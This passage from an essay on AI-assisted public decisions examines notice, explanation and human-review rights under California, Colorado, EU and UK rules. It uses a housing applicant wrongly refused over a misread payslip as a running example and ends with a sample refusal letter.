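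California requires a business to give people notice by the time it collects the information it plans to process. Zweifel-Keegan explains that the notice must cover the types of personal information that affect the output, whether the output is the only factor in the decision, what role a human plays, and how the business would decide if the person opted out. Afterwards, the person can ask for the output and how the business used it. A business does not have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to someone with authority to overturn the decision.

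The appeal would help the applicant with the back payment more than the opt-out, because she would have had little reason to object in advance to a machine reading her payslip. An opt-out suits people who already expect the system to misjudge them, such as those whose income varies every month.

### Colorado's explanations and reviews

A landlord in Colorado can give the required notice before using an AI system by posting a prominent link near its application form. After an adverse decision, the landlord has 30 days to describe the decision and the system's role in plain language, according to the text of the Act from the Colorado General Assembly. The landlord must also explain how to get more details, correct wrong data and request a human review.

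The Colorado Department of Law's August draft of the rules would also have required the landlord to describe any human reviewer's part. One sample letter is for a person refused a grant towards the costs of buying a home. It says that an automated system was used, an employee reviewed the decision, and her income is above the $75,000 limit.

That sample would work badly for the housing applicant. "Reviewed by an employee" would overstate what officer 14 did in 40 seconds, and the letter gives the limit but not the income figure. She would have to make a second request, for the personal data used in the decision, to learn that the figure was 3,300. Under the draft, the reply would have to include every input and output about her, but the landlord could take 45 days to send it.

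Business groups want the reply to contain less. Crenshaw, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce about the October draft, argued that disclosing scores and other outputs could let people work out how a company's model operates. The Chamber wants companies to disclose only the categories of data behind an output. Its concern is reasonable for fraud scores, because someone who submits hundreds of false applications could learn a lot from the results. But the applicant needs to see the 3,300 figure, and a list of categories would show only the word "income".

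Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment filed on the same draft by graduate student Kerry Thornhill, uses a job applicant as an example. She has nothing to check if the employer tells her that it considered "employment information", but if it tells her that it recorded four months of relevant experience and required twelve, she can dispute the record or how the employer applied the requirement.

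The Act lets people correct facts but not opinions, predictions or scores. The applicant could therefore correct her recorded pay, or a wrong household size that had lowered her urgency score, but not the score itself. The August draft would have required the landlord to repeat the decision with the corrected data if she asked.

She can also request a human review to the extent that it is commercially reasonable. The Act requires the reviewer to be trained, to have authority to override the decision, and to look at the primary evidence instead of simply following the system. Crenshaw's description of the Act includes only the training and authority. Lathrop GPM's *Colorado enacts new law regulating automated decision making technology* notes that the reviewer must also have enough information to understand the output's purpose, limitations and main factors.

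The August draft added detail to this right:

- The landlord would confirm the request within 10 days and answer it within 45.
- The reviewer would be someone other than the original decision-maker or a subordinate of that person, whenever feasible.
- AI and other automated decision-making technology could not assist the reviewer.
- Where possible, the landlord would suspend the adverse outcome during the review.
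- A review would count as commercially reasonable, unless the landlord proved otherwise, if the harm was a severe and irreversible denial of a basic need.

The rules adopted in November may differ, so landlords should take their deadlines from the adopted text. Even under the August terms, an applicant could wait 30 days for the explanation and another 45 for the review, and by then someone else would probably be living in the flat. Suspending the outcome, which might mean holding the flat for a week or two, would help her more than a slightly shorter deadline.

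### What counts as an explanation

In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) on what an explanation of an automated decision must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her creditworthiness too low. When she asked the agency how it had reached that result, it cited trade secrecy to avoid giving her a proper answer.

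The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency had actually applied to her data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result.

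An explanation based on a hypothetical change can be accurate and still hide a mistake. If the housing office writes, "You would have met the income limit if your monthly pay had been 300 lower," the applicant might conclude that she earns too much and give up, even if the office used the wrong pay figure. "We took 3,300 from your latest payslip" is just as short and would show her which document to check. An institution that explains a decision through a hypothetical change should therefore also give the figure it used and its source.

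The court required case-by-case decisions on trade secrets. A company that wants to withhold information must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. A country can't have a rule, as Austria did, that normally denies access whenever a trade secret is at stake. In Colorado, the company first decides for itself whether to withhold information and must tell the consumer if it does. The European procedure is fairer because the company doesn't judge its own claim, but it is slow for someone who needs a home. Most housing refusals shouldn't need it, because the applicant's pay isn't a trade secret, though the formula in the supplier's urgency model may be.

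The right in *Dun & Bradstreet* comes from the GDPR's rules on solely automated decisions, so an office could try to avoid it by saying that an officer made the decision. Article 86 of the EU AI Act partly fills this gap, because it applies even if a person makes the final decision, as long as the organisation bases that decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right depends on the Act's classification of high-risk systems, so people probably can't use it before December 2027.

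The payslip error shows a possible weakness in Article 86. The drafting agent recommends who is eligible for housing, so it is probably high-risk, and the office would have to explain the agent's part in the decision. The extraction model might be exempt as a narrow procedural tool. If so, the office could explain that the agent recommended refusal because of income, without mentioning that another model had supplied the income figure. A court could reasonably treat the source of the figure as one of the "main elements" of the decision, but the article doesn't settle this.

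### Registers with missing entries

The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a template for publishing what an algorithmic tool does, why a public body uses it and how people oversee it. In autumn 2023, 32 of the 87 government bodies that answered a National Audit Office survey were already using AI. The government announced in February 2024 that central departments would have to use the standard, but the Guardian reported in November 2024 that the register still had only nine records. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee counted 33 in January 2025.

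The register has grown since, but judging whether it is complete would take a separate count of the tools that belong in it. The requirement also doesn't cover local councils, so a council's housing office could use all three of its AI systems without publishing a record.

The Netherlands has better evidence because its Court of Audit counted AI systems separately from the public algorithm register. In 2024 it asked 70 central government organisations what AI they used, and they reported 433 systems. Only about 5% were in the register, which was not yet compulsory. US agencies must publish inventories of the AI they use, but in 2023 the congressional audit office, GAO, found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of the 20 inventories it examined.

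Companies have done no better where they decide for themselves whether a duty applies. New York City requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish a bias audit and notify candidates. Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for *Null Compliance* (2024) and found 18 audits and 13 notices. Some of the others may not have used a tool the law covers, but an outsider can't tell them from employers that ignored the law.

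An office could remedy these failures fairly simply by refusing to pay for a system, or to connect it to live cases, until the system's register entry is public. The entry should also include how often officers change the system's recommendations, since a careful office and a careless one would both write that "an officer makes the final decision".

### Few people read notices, and few appeal

The objection that nobody reads notices is largely right about notices shown before use. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch invited 543 students to join a fictional social network. About three-quarters skipped the privacy policy entirely, and nearly all missed a term requiring them to hand over their first-born child as payment. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014) tracked visitors to online software shops and found that only one or two in a thousand opened the licence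 agreement.

Australia's new disclosures will appear in privacy policies. They may help regulators, journalists and advice workers, who have reason to read them. But an organisation shouldn't treat a paragraph in its privacy policy as evidence that an applicant knew about the AI.

People who receive a refusal letter have just lost something and want to know why, but most don't challenge the refusal. Figures on the right to contest automated decisions are scarce, so the best evidence comes from US health insurance, where people and software both take part in refusals. According to the health research organisation KFF, people with insurance from the federal marketplace appealed fewer than 1% of denied claims in 2023. In Medicare Advantage, the private version of Medicare, patients and doctors appealed 11.7% of refusals to approve treatment in advance that year, and insurers fully or partly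 reversed 81.7% of the appealed refusals.

This suggests that many people with good cases never appealed, although the share of all refusals that were wrong may be lower than four-fifths, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. An institution therefore can't take a low number of challenges as evidence that its decisions are right.

The same arithmetic applies to the housing office. Suppose the agent wrongly recommends refusing 20 people in a month and the officers catch 8 of the mistakes, so 12 wrong refusals go out. If one in ten refused applicants complains, whether or not the refusal was right, only one of the 12 is likely to reach a reviewer. Even if the reviewer corrects that mistake, the other 11 people would still go without help. If a clearer letter led half of the 12 to complain, six would reach a reviewer.

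The office can help people who don't challenge their refusals by treating each successful challenge as a sign of a possible fault in the system and searching the step records for similar refusals.

### When the second review repeats the first

A second reviewer may fail for the same reasons as the first. If she sees the same screen, with 3,300 and "over the limit", and knows a colleague has already agreed, she has even more reason than officer 14 to approve the refusal.

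Appeals over British disability benefits suggest how much an internal review can miss. People who disagree with a decision on Personal Independence Payment must normally ask the department to reconsider before they can appeal to a tribunal. In recent years, about two-thirds of those whose appeals reached a hearing have won, although the department had already looked at their cases twice. Only people who persisted reach the tribunal, and it often hears evidence that the department didn't have. But a further review is useful partly because people can explain the facts to someone new.

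What the reviewer examines matters as much as who she is. In one of the Colorado Department of Law's August examples, a shop refuses a customer a credit card. The reviewer confirms that the system worked properly and that the customer's credit score was below the threshold, and the review can end there. A housing reviewer who followed this example might test the income rule, find that it correctly compares 3,300 with 3,000, and uphold the mistaken refusal. The draft handles missing evidence better. In another example, a landlord's system counts rental violations without recording that an investigation cleared the tenant. Rerunning the system would not reveal this, so the reviewer must read the tenant's evidence.

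The August ban on AI assistance would stop the landlord from giving the reviewer a new score or recommendation. But it would not guarantee an independent review, because Colorado's exclusion for summarising tools would probably still let the reviewer read an AI summary, which might omit the same fact as the first one. Requiring her to read the original of any document that the challenge concerns would be more useful than banning all software, since she may need a translation or a search tool to get through a long file.

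The housing office could give each challenge to an officer who hasn't worked on the case, and show her the form, the payslip and the applicant's objection before she sees the earlier decision. If 40 people a month challenged decisions and each review took 17 minutes, the reviews would take about 11 hours a month, or 4% of the two officers' time. The office could also send a sample of the refusals it upholds to another council for checking, since its own officers may all misread the income rules in the same way.

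### A letter for the refused applicant

The housing office could put the explanation into the refusal letter itself:

> We have refused your application for social housing because we recorded your monthly pay as 3,300, and the limit is 3,000. An AI model read your pay from the payslip you sent on 2 November, and a software rule compared it with the limit. An AI agent obtained a letter from your landlord and drafted this refusal. A housing officer approved the draft on 10 November. She saw the pay figure but did not open your payslip or your form. Another AI model scored how urgently you need a home at 71 out of 100, but the score was not a reason for this refusal. Please check the pay figure, which may be too high if your payslip includes back pay, a bonus or another one-off payment. If you think we are wrong, you can phone, write or visit the office by 8 December. An officer who has not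 worked on your case will read your payslip and form before she sees this decision, and will answer within 10 working days. If we change the decision, you will keep your original application date.

Software could fill in most of this from the step records. Version numbers and suppliers' names can go on a linked page for investigators, since most applicants won't want them. The sentence about the landlord belongs in the letter even though his reply didn't affect the result, because the applicant may not know he has heard about her plans to move.

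A manager will probably want to delete the sentence about the unopened payslip. Replacing it with "an officer reviewed your application" would make the letter misleading. Having officers open the payslip instead would take about a minute per case.

The office should test the letter before relying on it. It could give 40 people a sample payslip that includes a back payment, show half of them this letter and half the old one, and ask whether the refusal is correct. If 15 of the 20 with the new letter find the mistake and only 4 of the 20 with the old letter do, the extra sentences are worth keeping. If hardly anyone finds it with either letter, the office should try a shorter version or print the line from the payslip next to the figure.
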